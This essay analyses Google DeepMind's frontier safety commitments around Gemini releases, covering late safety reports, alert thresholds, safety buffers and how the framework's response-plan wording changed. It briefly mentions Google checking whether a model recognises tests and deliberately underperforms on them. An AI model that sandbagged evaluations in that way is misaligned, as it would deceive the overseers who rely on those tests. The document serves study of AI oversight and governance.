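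The White House pledge is otherwise more demanding than the Seoul one, since it calls for a report on every significant new release. It covers models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 at the time. Fortune thought the pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given Google's claims that the model beat its rivals, this holds whether the frontier means the models of 2023 or those of March 2025. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, so it did not lapse with the change of president in January 2025. Fortune also pointed to a similar reporting promise in the G7 code of conduct, which Google had accepted in October 2023.

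Thirty-four days after launch, Google published the kind of report the White House pledge describes. How late that was depends on the standard. One argument in the discussion was that companies should have a month after public release, because a same-day deadline would rush the tests and make safety staff work on the wrong things. By that standard, Google's first model card was on time and its dangerous-capability results were three days late, which is a small fault. The delay looked worse because Google had announced no date in advance, so nobody outside the company knew how long the wait would be.

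The letter's defender then changed the argument, saying that the lateness mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested thoroughly before release, which it *had* promised to do. This allegation is more serious, but it repeats the one under commitment I, and supporting it requires evidence about testing that Google has not published.

Stein-Perlman conceded part of the argument after someone replied, pointing him to PauseAI's briefing and to UK AISI's late access. He apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about those particular commitments, so he may still have doubted that the breach was worth a campaign.

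### Whether the lawmakers chose the right target

He doubted the campaign partly because he thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on. In his view, most of the risk comes from internal deployment, when a company uses a new model for its own work before anyone outside has seen it. At that stage the model could already be writing the company's code or helping to build its successor. A rule that ties reports to public release gives outsiders no information about that period, and it takes up the time of the staff who would have to study internal deployment.

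The letter's defender replied that some transparency is better than none, and that critics have more leverage where a company has made a promise. The defender described Google's promise as covering only external deployments, but commitment I extends "across the AI lifecycle" and, where appropriate, to before and during training. Campaigners could have used it to ask about internal use as well. Outsiders can more easily check for a report at public release, though, because they can see when a release happens.

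Stein-Perlman also objected that other companies did worse. He ranked Google third at worst for publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. The record from 2025 mostly supports him:

- xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, by the time of the letter.
- Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan.
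- OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, 22 days after releasing it. Google's first card took exactly as long.

Google compares less well with its competitors on outside testers. The Future of Life Institute lists nine that OpenAI named for GPT-5, including UK AISI and its American counterpart, and two that Anthropic named for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google gave its testers longer access than OpenAI did, but didn't name them in its technical report. Since its two closest competitors named theirs, the lawmakers' request was practical.

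Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because it was close by. People in the online discussion added that Google DeepMind was further ahead in AI, and that its comparatively good reputation meant its lapse was less well known than those of Meta and xAI. These are decent reasons for British campaigners to start with Google, but they do not show that its conduct was unusually bad. The lawmakers' statement that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards is hard to reconcile with what the other companies were doing.

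### What ministers and Google did next

Ministers had taken a position before the letter appeared. On 2 July 2025, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered a written question about whether the government would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. She replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in regular discussions with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Five days later, she was asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. She repeated her earlier answer word for word, without giving an assessment (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She also welcomed Google's newest framework and its plans to publish safety cases.

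In December 2025, Isaac and Larter announced a memorandum under which Google DeepMind would share models, data and ideas with UK AISI and expand their joint work from testing into research. Isaac and Larter did not promise any dates for safety reports. The government's wider memorandum with the company is non-binding, as Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in an answer published on Parallel Parliament.

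In July 2026 Hassabis called on the United States to create a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a watchdog would make many of the lawmakers' requests unnecessary, but the proposal was for governments and did not change Google's own promises.

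Google's practice has moved towards what the lawmakers wanted, although nothing shows that the letter caused the change. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that it runs early-warning evaluations for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". A public preview is external, so this wording comes close to the letter's definition of deployment. However, it covers when Google tests a model, not when it publishes the results.

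Google has become faster at publishing safety results. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, noted that the results for Gemini 3 came with the public release and not a month later. Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October, the day Argon went on general release, and Google issued the model's full safety report the same month. Selected users had had access to Argon since 30 September, but the lawmakers defined deployment in terms of public access. Prompt publication is still more a habit than the dated promise the lawmakers requested, though newer laws may now require some of it.

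Google has made less progress on naming testers. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it referred to "third party evaluator(s)" without identifying them. It did name Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a laboratory trial with several AI models, but the Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro. About three weeks after the launch, Isaac and Larter listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test Google's models, "including Gemini 3". They did not say which of them had tested for which risk, or when. Google said the outside tests had used "a similar earlier version" of the model, which suggests at least some of the tests took place before release.

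UK AISI's role is still hard to establish from public sources. In January 2026 a parliamentarian, assuming that Google had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan would not discuss it, saying that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has access to because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unless UK AISI publishes its own results, the public depends on the developer to disclose whether and when the institute tested a model.

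## How an early-warning alert threshold works

Google sets its alert thresholds below the critical capability levels (CCLs) because its models may improve between rounds of testing. An alert, such as the one Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered for cyberattack capability, is therefore evidence about future models as well as the current one. How worrying it is depends on how far below the CCL Google set the threshold.

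### The safety buffer

Google cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues (2025), for its reasoning about alerts. The paper explains that developers leave a "safety buffer" because they cannot run dangerous-capability tests constantly. A developer first chooses the size of the buffer, measured in computing power or months. It then works out which test results would show that a model is that far from the dangerous level, and uses those results as the alert threshold.

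Let C be the CCL, A the alert threshold, and G the largest gain in capability that the developer expects before the next round of tests. The alert is low enough if

A + G ≤ C

If a model scores below A and its successors gain at most G, they stay below A + G and therefore below C. The developer can then release them without running the full tests on each one. G has to cover all the progress in the interval, however many models come out, so three small updates can use up the buffer just as one large update can.

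In a hypothetical example, the CCL is at 100 points and the developer expects a gain of at most 20 before the next tests, so it sets the alert at 80.

| Case | Score of tested model | Gain before next tests | Score of successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the alert | 70 | At most 20 | At most 90, below the CCL |
| Above the alert | 85 | At most 20 | Up to 105, possibly above the CCL |
| Unexpected jump | 75 | 30 | 105, above the CCL with no alert beforehand |

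The model that scores 85 is still 15 points below the CCL, and a successor that gains only 10 points will also be below it. But the developer can no longer assume that the successor will stay below the CCL, so it has to test it. In the last case, the developer followed its rule but still had an untested model above the CCL because it had underestimated G. Google tries to catch such cases by testing at regular intervals and whenever it sees an exceptional jump in capability.

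Faster progress makes G larger, so an alert threshold that was low enough may become too high. The developer can test more often, which reduces G, or lower the alert threshold. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google allows for both if its buffer is "no longer adequate".

Google once specified the size of the buffer. In version 1.0, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. (Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into one measure.) The buffer matched these intervals, so Google would choose tests that it was confident a model would "pass", by showing worrying abilities, before the model came within a sixfold increase or three months of the CCL.

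Version 3.1 contains neither figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside rating of company policies, gave Google 10% for the frequency of its tests because Google refers to a safety buffer without describing it or saying what determines how often it tests. Without that information, an outsider can understand the reasoning behind the buffer but cannot check whether the inequality holds.

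### The continuity assumption

G is a forecast, so it is useful only if AI progress is reasonably predictable. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption "approximate continuity". They expect general AI capabilities to grow with computing power, research effort and data, without large sudden jumps.

The assumption is that capabilities improve smoothly as inputs such as research effort grow, not that they improve smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and models could improve enormously within a few months while still following the expected curve. The sixfold rule in version 1.0 fits this assumption well because effective compute tracks some of the inputs. A buffer of a fixed number of months also requires assuming that the inputs won't grow much faster than before.

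Continuity alone is also not quite enough for a buffer to work. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post on disagreements about AI safety, points out that a continuous curve can be so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. A reader's comment on the post mentions a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits the rate of change and is closer to what a buffer requires. If capability rises by at most L points per unit of input, and a developer adds N units between tests, then G is at most L × N. Shah and colleagues expect progress to be predictable as well as continuous, but they don't estimate L for any dangerous capability.

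Early-warning alert thresholds allow for some unexpected jumps in a model's abilities. A jump is tolerable if it doesn't take the model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, if such jumps are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if it affects a narrow ability rather than all abilities at once.

Shah and colleagues argue partly from history that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying hard to improve. Their explanation is that research on such a technology splits into many smaller problems. If all of them matter, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and the surprises tend to average out. They cite Grace, who searched for historical exceptions and found several leaps equal to more than a century of earlier progress,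 but concluded from the search that such a leap in AI was fairly unlikely.

They also cite evidence from AI itself. Owen found that forecasts of scores on broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues found that something like general competence rises smoothly across a 100,000-fold range of computing power. These results support the assumption, although an error of 20 points is large for a developer who wants to place an alert precisely.

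Sudden gains do occur on individual tasks, and researchers call them "emergence". Most are no larger than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90% correct, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect. In both cases, computing power had increased roughly tenfold or more, so a developer that tested after every sixfold increase might have seen part of the rise before it was complete.

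Some jumps also result from how the task is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only for completing them all. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. The rise would have been much smaller if the model had received credit for each step. Shah and colleagues accept that this is only partly reassuring, because in practice the whole task often has to succeed. This also applies to someone planning a cyberattack.

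Finally, they considered specific ways a future jump might happen and found them unlikely. They were most convinced by the idea of a threshold effect, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. But they replied that other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress in large jumps.

### Where the assumption is weakest

Most of this evidence concerns general ability, while a CCL concerns one kind of harm. Owen found that scores on individual tasks are often unpredictable even when the overall score is predictable. Shah and colleagues answer that serious harm takes several skills, so a model that suddenly improves at one would still be limited by the others. This argument is good for a model acting alone but weaker for a model that helps a person, since an attacker who already has most of the skills may need help with only one.

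A model can also become more capable after its tests, without further training, as users find better prompts and connect it to better tools. Glazunov and Brand, whom Shah and colleagues cite, improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with methods such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step. If people outside the company discover such a method, everyone with access to the model gains abilities that the developer never tested. *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that a developer who relies on a model's lack of ability must show a large margin of safety. G should therefore include likely improvements in how people use a released model as well as the gains from training the next one.

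New training methods are another problem. Shah and colleagues think a radically different method is unlikely to produce a large jump in capabilities, but they don't rule it out. They accept that past trends may not hold after a big enough change in how developers build AI, and that they would then have to rethink their whole approach.

The tests may also underestimate a model's capability. If they do so by up to E points, the alert must be set lower to satisfy A + G + E ≤ C. According to *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a sudden rise in test results may mean that dangerous capabilities have started growing faster, or that earlier tests understated them. In the second case, a developer may have cleared earlier models by mistake. Google addresses one source of such errors in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which has a section on whether the model recognises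 tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5

In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google cited its tests of Gemini 2.0 as a reason to expect the new model to stay below the critical capability levels (CCLs). This reasoning relies on the buffer between the alert thresholds and the CCLs. It holds only if Gemini 2.0 was below the alert thresholds, Gemini 2.5 arrived before the next regular round of tests was due, and the capability gain between the two models was smaller than the buffer.

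The last premise was the most doubtful. In the June technical report, Google explained that it had run its full set of tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. A jump is hardest to reconcile with the continuity assumption when the improvement is this broad. The improvements don't prove that there was a jump, since Google may have put in enough extra computing power and research to explain them. But they were a good reason to test the new model rather than rely on the old results.

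Those test results matched the forecast, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no CCL. The cyber alert is also consistent with the forecast, because a model that starts below the alert threshold and improves by less than the buffer can end up between the threshold and the CCL. The buffer is meant to allow for this. One correct forecast is only modest evidence that the buffer was large enough, especially as Google has not published how close the model came to the CCL.

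The tests of Gemini 2.0 could support a claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCLs. They could not show whether it was below the alert thresholds, because the buffer allows a successor to cross an alert threshold without warning. Google could not know whether it needed a response plan for cyberattacks until it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The unknown date of the Gemini 2.5 Pro tests therefore matters to the complaint about safeguards as well as the complaint about timing.

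Once a model has reached an alert, the inference no longer works for that risk, because the model's score is at least A and a successor that gains G may reach or exceed C. The developer then has to test each meaningfully stronger successor directly, even if the gain turns out to be small.

This is why the only dangerous-capability tests Google repeated for the 6 May version were some of the cyber ones. Google again did extra cyber testing for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 because previous models had crossed the alert threshold.

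Google has stated the general rule with varying confidence. In the May 2025 card, it wrote that if a model stays below an alert, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL. In the June technical report, it wrote that they were "unlikely" to reach it. In the February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it returned to "can assume". "Unlikely" is more accurate because G is an estimate.

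Google still uses one model's results to judge another. The safety section of Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the company's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Extending results from a stronger model to a weaker one is safer than extending them to the stronger model's successor, because it doesn't require a forecast of progress. However, the second model must really be weaker at the dangerous task.

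### How Google sets the thresholds

A capability threshold need not be a single score. For a model that finds security flaws in software, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests a test score, the number of flaws the model finds from a given list, or a description such as high-school-level performance. In version 3.1, Google says its alert thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information.

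The mix of evidence depends on the risk. For CBRN threats, Google combined multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions, experts' attempts to extract dangerous help and other evidence into what it called a "holistic, expert-led decision". For AI research, under version 3.1, Google can also consider how much its own work has sped up. Google reasons that attackers may try harder than it does to get help with an attack, but no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

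Judgement is hard to avoid because most of the tests are indirect. Shah and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. They can instead test whether the model answers questions about how to make a pathogen. A model that does badly probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may still fail to help in practice. The test is therefore better suited to raising an alert than to showing that a model has reached a CCL. Google took this approach with Gemini 3 Pro, using two sets of cyber challenges. The model reached the alert threshold on the first set, and Google concluded from the second, which was harder and more realistic, that the model was below the CCL.

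If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it also treats the model as possibly having reached it and applies safeguards accordingly. This precaution allows for uncertainty about the current model and is separate from the alert's buffer, which allows for progress by later models.

Google's model cards and reports give many test scores, but usually not the score that would trigger an alert. Readers can sometimes work out a minimum for that score. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a good human-written solution scores 1. Google reported that this was below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27, but the card doesn't show by how much.

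A fixed number would have drawbacks, since models improve beyond what tests can measure and experts may notice things that a score doesn't capture. Keeping the number secret also has drawbacks. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, developers should agree on thresholds when they design a test rather than during the evaluation, but outsiders cannot check whether Google does this. They also cannot easily tell when Google moves a threshold, which version 3.1 allows it to do in either direction. After Google revised its framework in 2025, for example, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach a CBRN alert threshold that an earlier model had reached under the old method.

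Unlike alert thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 concern the current model rather than its successors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes them as triggering assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model can reach a TCL without an equivalent warning.

### "Significantly below" or "marginally earlier"

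Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs in the May 2025 card, and as "marginally earlier" in the glossary of version 3.1 eleven months later.

Taken literally, these phrases imply very different margins. On the invented scale above, an alert significantly below the CCL might be at 80, which leaves 20 points before the CCL, and one marginally below it might be at 97, which leaves three. If models can gain 20 points between tests, the second alert is far too high, because a model could go from below it to well above the CCL without warning. It would be low enough only if Google tested often enough to keep G to three points or less.

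The two descriptions can be reconciled. "Below" refers to capability and "earlier" to time, and a large gap in capability may not last long when models improve quickly. In 2025, when the gap was supposedly significant, Google still thought that revisions in the next few months could reach the cyber CCL. Google also promises more testing under version 3.1, which may justify a smaller buffer. It has also redefined the cyber CCL in terms of expected harm, so the two phrases describe distances from different points.

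Version 3.1 also lets Google raise the threshold after an alert if the risk is acceptable and the model's capabilities "remain distant from a CCL". The new phrase fits poorly with this provision, because a model that has reached an alert set only marginally before the CCL should not be distant from it, unless the alert was in the wrong place. The change of wording is therefore only weak evidence that Google moved its thresholds closer to the CCLs.

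Google answers the complaint about safeguards by saying that an alert is only an early warning. The 2025 description supports this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a model could reach an alert and still be well short of the CCL. For models that Google assesses under version 3.1, the glossary implies that a model reaching an alert is much closer to the CCL, which makes it harder to argue that stronger safeguards can wait.

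## What the framework requires after an alert: safeguards or a response plan

A model can trigger an alert without having reached the critical capability level (CCL) that the alert warns of, so it isn't obvious what Google must do next. Google has changed its wording on this in every version of the framework. Most of the changes affect only a sentence or two, but they help determine whether Google may release the model with only its usual protections.

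The framework's wording could mean that Google must add safeguards to the model that triggered the alert, or only that it must plan a response, which may consist of preparing for later models.

### How the wording changed

Version 2.0 of the framework was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.0 covered Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and version 3.1 covers the models from Gemini 3.5 Flash onward.

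| Point | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to plan | "we will formulate a response plan" | Analysis "will inform the formulation and application of a response plan" | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0; the glossary adds "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL" |
| Safeguards | "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds" | "Central to most response plans" | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 |
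| Approval of the plan | Not mentioned | "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Putting work on hold | "would put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protocols | Plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Model far from the CCL | Not mentioned | Plan "may involve the adoption of additional capability assessment processes" | Same as 2.0 | Plan "may include updating the alert threshold" |
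| Model below every CCL | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "acceptable level of severe risk" | "acceptable level of risk", if the model is also below every TCL |

Google promised a response plan outright in version 1.0. Since version 2.0, it has promised to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to analyse the risk, with help from internal and external experts "as needed", and the plan follows from that work. Google also began to mention applying the plan as well as drawing it up, so failing to carry out a plan would violate the later versions on either reading.

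The sentence in version 1.0 about applying mitigations is the most direct support for the safeguards reading in any version. In version 2.0, Google replaced that sentence with the statement that mitigations would be central to "most" response plans, which has stayed in the framework since. (Google earlier called alert thresholds "evaluation thresholds.")

### Who approves the plan and who can stop a release

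Google said who would approve a response plan only in Version 2.0, which gave three examples of suitable bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A critic who asks which of them approved the plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when, is therefore asking about a step Google had promised.

Google left this promise out of version 3.0. It added a one-paragraph governance section to version 3.1, but the section doesn't name any body or mention response plans. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is a review by a staff member at GovAI, a research centre that Google had thanked for its input on version 2.0. The reviewer objected that the section doesn't specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

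Some internal oversight remains. Since version 3.0, Google has promised to assess at least once a year whether it is following the framework, and to have governance bodies review that assessment. But Google released more than half a dozen Gemini models in the year after version 3.0, so a yearly review could come long after the decision it was meant to check.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also omit the option to pause work after an alert. Under version 1.0, Google would either pause or take other measures. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause if the readily available safeguards are not good enough.

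Google did tighten its requirements for models that reach a CCL. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before general availability, but version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment. For misuse risks, this requirement doesn't extend to internal use or further development. Under version 3.1's security rules, however, Google accepts further development of a model that has reached a CCL only if its weights have the recommended level of protection or Google judges their protection adequate for some other reason.

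Google can still hold back a model whenever it likes, and Digital Journal reported that it did so with Gemini 4 Argon. But there is now no published wording that specifies when an alert should lead to a pause.

### The case that an alert demands safeguards

The argument for the safeguards reading has three premises:

1. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will draw up a response plan and apply it.
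2. Safeguards are central to most response plans.
3. The exception is for models that are still distant from the CCL.

It follows that a model that has reached an alert and is not distant from the CCL should get safeguards.

The first two premises come almost directly from the text of versions 2.0 to 3.1. The third is an interpretation, because Google never wrote that distance was the only exception. It is still the natural reading of version 3.1, where the statement that safeguards are central to most plans is followed immediately by a "However" sentence about distant models. Version 2.0 is structured similarly, with safeguards as the normal response, a possible pause if they aren't strong enough, and possible extra testing if the model is "quite distant" from the CCL.

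Two other passages support this reading. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google says it applies mitigations "where appropriate" before a model reaches a CCL, "as described in the process below", and the process that follows is the one for alerts. Version 3.0 also describes a decision about whether a model "has met or will meet a CCL" and, if so, whether it needs further mitigations. A model that has reached an alert may well be one that "will meet" the CCL after an update. Version 3.1's rules for accepting risk no longer include that phrase.

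The purpose of an alert supports the same conclusion. Safeguards take time to build and test, and the buffer below the CCL gives Google that time. The early warning would achieve little if Google waited until a model reached the CCL to start work. Google evidently had this in mind in version 1.0, which called for a pause or some other measure if a model reached the threshold before safeguards were ready.

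The argument has two gaps, however. One is that no version of the framework sets a deadline for applying the plan or requires Google to finish before it releases the model. Google could therefore accept the whole argument and still sell the model while it worked on the safeguards.

The other gap is that the framework doesn't say how strong the mitigations must be. Companies already use many of the measures on Google's list, such as safety training and monitoring, on ordinary chatbots. If an alert requires Google only to apply some mitigations from its list, a model may meet that requirement before anyone has tested it. The safeguards reading matters in practice only if "the application of the mitigations" means protections aimed at the particular danger and strong enough to reduce it. Version 1.0 had a scale that could have supplied such a standard. Its "Level 1" deployment mitigations were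 those "targeting the critical capability", one step above general safety training and filters. But Google hadn't yet decided which level to require for each CCL, and it dropped the scale in version 2.0.

### The case that an alert demands only a plan

The plan reading relies more on how the different parts of the framework fit together:

1. The framework's formal process for building, testing and approving safeguards applies to models that have reached a CCL or, in version 3.1, a Tracked Capability Level (TCL).
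2. A model can reach an alert threshold without reaching either.
3. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google deems such a model an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.
4. In version 3.1, the purpose of a response plan is to prepare for future models that reach a CCL.

Google may therefore release the model that triggered the alert without new safeguards, as long as it has a plan for its successors.

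The first premise is well supported. The GovAI reviewer also concluded that earlier versions tied their mitigation requirements mainly to CCLs. In Google's announcement of version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company conducts safety-case reviews before external launches "when relevant CCLs are reached", but they didn't mention a similar review for alerts.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is the strongest point on Google's side. The rule is explicit, and it applies to the model being released, not its successors. Google's reason is that a model below every CCL "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. In version 3.1, Google also wrote that it may choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a CCL or TCL, because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. That makes it hard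 to argue that Google must have the full set of safeguards in place when a model reaches the alert threshold.

But the rule applies only to the risks that the framework covers, and Google added a footnote in version 3.0 saying that a model below every CCL may still get mitigations before deployment. The rule also didn't exist when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 2.0. Google could say that the rule states what it had always meant, but people who read the framework in March 2025 couldn't have known that.

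Version 3.1 allows Google to change an alert threshold as part of a response plan if the model is distant from the CCL and its risks "remain acceptable". If every model below the CCL were automatically acceptable, the second condition would add nothing for cyberattacks, which have no TCL. The wording therefore suggests that a model could pose an unacceptable risk after reaching an alert threshold but before reaching the CCL. It suggests this only weakly, because official documents often contain redundant phrases.

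The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. The glossary defines a response plan as preparation for future models, and the next sentence of the same entry repeats that mitigations are central to most plans. Both sentences can be true if Google tries out safeguards on the current model so that they are ready for the next one. The main text also tells Google to analyse the risk posed by the model that reached the alert, which would be odd if the response concerned only later models.

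In another small difference, the glossary describes response plans as following a "new" alert threshold, while the main text describes them as following whenever a model reaches one. The glossary's wording could allow one plan to cover a whole series of models that cross the same threshold, whereas the main text requires at least a new review for each model. A single word is weak evidence here, because Google did not draft the document with legal precision. Rijo noticed, for example, that its change log refers to CBRN "levels" in the plural when the framework defines only one new level for CBRN.

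The plan reading is better on release, at least under versions 3.0 and 3.1, because an alert doesn't make a model unfit for release and neither version requires new safeguards before release. The safeguards reading is better on what the plan should contain. If a model is close to the CCL, Google's wording gives readers reason to expect safeguards in the plan, and a plan without them needs an explanation. That expectation was stronger under version 2.0 because Google had not yet adopted the rule that models below every CCL are acceptable.

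### "Most", "may", "will" and "intend"

The word "most" makes the central sentence nearly impossible for Google to violate. Google could leave safeguards out of any particular plan and call it an exception. To show a violation, a critic would have to see many plans and find safeguards missing or marginal in at least half of them. Readers can still learn from the sentence what to expect in general, but it doesn't commit Google to anything for a given model.

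When Google wrote that a response plan "may involve" a pause, it didn't commit itself to pausing, so removing the sentence in version 3.0 didn't release it from a duty. But the removal did deprive critics of useful evidence, since they had been able to cite the sentence as proof that Google itself considered a pause a proper response to an alert.

"Will" is the firmest of these words, and Google uses it for the assessment that follows an alert, so ignoring an alert would clearly break a commitment. But the word does not have the same force everywhere. In the sentence about safeguards, Google uses it to make a forecast about most plans. In the rule on models below every CCL, Google says such a model "will be deemed" an acceptable risk, so there the firm wording supports release.

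In version 2.0, Google used the word "intend" when describing regular testing. Since version 3.0, it has written that it conducts its assessments. Google has thus firmed up its wording on testing, even though it has loosened its wording on alerts.

In version 2.0, which was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This sentence weakened every promise in the document. Taken literally, it meant that if rivals did less, Google could set aside even the steps it said it would take. Google removed the sentence in version 3.0 and kept only the milder point that safeguards work best when the whole industry applies them.

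### Four hard cases

The two readings give similar answers when a model is far below or well above the CCL, but different answers in between. The examples below use the invented scale from the safety buffer discussion, with the CCL at 100, the alert at 80, and an expected gain of at most 20 points before the next tests.

Suppose a model scores 99, just under the CCL. On the plan reading, its risk is acceptable and Google can release it with ordinary protections, but on the safeguards reading it needs more protection because it is not "distant" from the CCL.

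The safeguards reading is much more sensible here because a one-point gap leaves almost no room for errors in the tests or for users who give the model better tools. Under version 3.1, Google typically checks for new capabilities after further training. A customer's new tool involves no training, so Google would have to rely on monitoring the released model to notice the change. A thief could also train stolen weights past the CCL, and Google could not recall them.

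Google could reply that the CCLs themselves are cautious. In version 2.0 of the framework, it called them "conservative" and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. That is a fair reason not to panic over a score of 99, but it does little to justify treating 99 and 81 alike.

Suppose that at launch, tests suggest a model's score is somewhere between 90 and 110, a range that spans the CCL threshold. Google's rule on acceptable risk applies when an assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no CCL. An assessment indicating that the model had reached the CCL would call for a safety case. This assessment indicates neither, and the framework has no separate rule for a model in this position.

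The plan reading does not permit Google to release such a model, because the argument depends on the finding that the model is below the CCL. Treating the model as if it had reached the CCL is safer, and Google has said it does this when it cannot rule the CCL out. But a company under pressure to launch could find a way to resolve the doubt. Google acknowledges in version 3.1 that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so a panel of its own experts could conclude from the same results that the model is probably at 95.

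Versions 2.0 and 3.0 both allow a plan that contains only more testing if the model is "quite distant" from the CCL. A model at 81 might qualify, and one at 97 would not. The two readings therefore differ only over the second model, for which a plan to test more often would be enough on the plan reading but not on the safeguards reading. Outsiders can't tell which case applies unless Google publishes the distance.

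In version 3.1, Google replaced the sentence about extra tests with the option to change the threshold. Google can still test more often under another part of the framework, and the word "most" leaves room for a plan without safeguards. But a plan that contains only tests now has less support in the text than it had in 2025. Tests also don't protect the public from misuse of the model already in service unless Google acts on the results.

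Google's plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro went beyond this minimum because it included faster work on safeguards as well as more frequent tests. In the plan, Google did not say that the new safeguards would be ready before people used the model.

Suppose a model scores 85 and Google then raises the alert threshold from 80 to 90. A later model could score 89 without triggering an alert and gain 20 points before the next tests, reaching 109. The new threshold is low enough only if the largest expected gain between tests is 10 points. To justify the change, Google would have to test about twice as often or have good evidence that progress is slower than it thought.

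There can be honest reasons for the change. For example, the original test may have been so easy that models could pass it without being much use to an attacker. Google allows the change only if the buffer stays "appropriate". It lists the change as something a plan may include, so setting a new threshold doesn't remove the duty to have a plan. Under the safeguards reading, Google would also need to show that the model was distant from the CCL before omitting safeguards.

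Outsiders cannot tell whether Google changed an alert threshold to correct it or because a model had crossed it. Nothing in the framework requires Google to publish an alert, an old threshold or a new one. Google aims to tell governments when a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which is a much higher bar than reaching an alert threshold. In version 1.0, Google was still exploring whether to notify "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached an alert threshold. The idea does not appear in the later versions.

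### Tracked levels and the gap for cyberattacks

The TCLs that Google added in version 3.1 partly settle the dispute because they require action on some models that have not reached a CCL.

When a model reaches the TCL for CBRN threats, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get internal approval before external deployment. The process for a CCL is similar, except that for a TCL Google doesn't have to prepare a safety case and recommends no particular level of security for the model's weights. It only has to judge that the weights are adequately protected.

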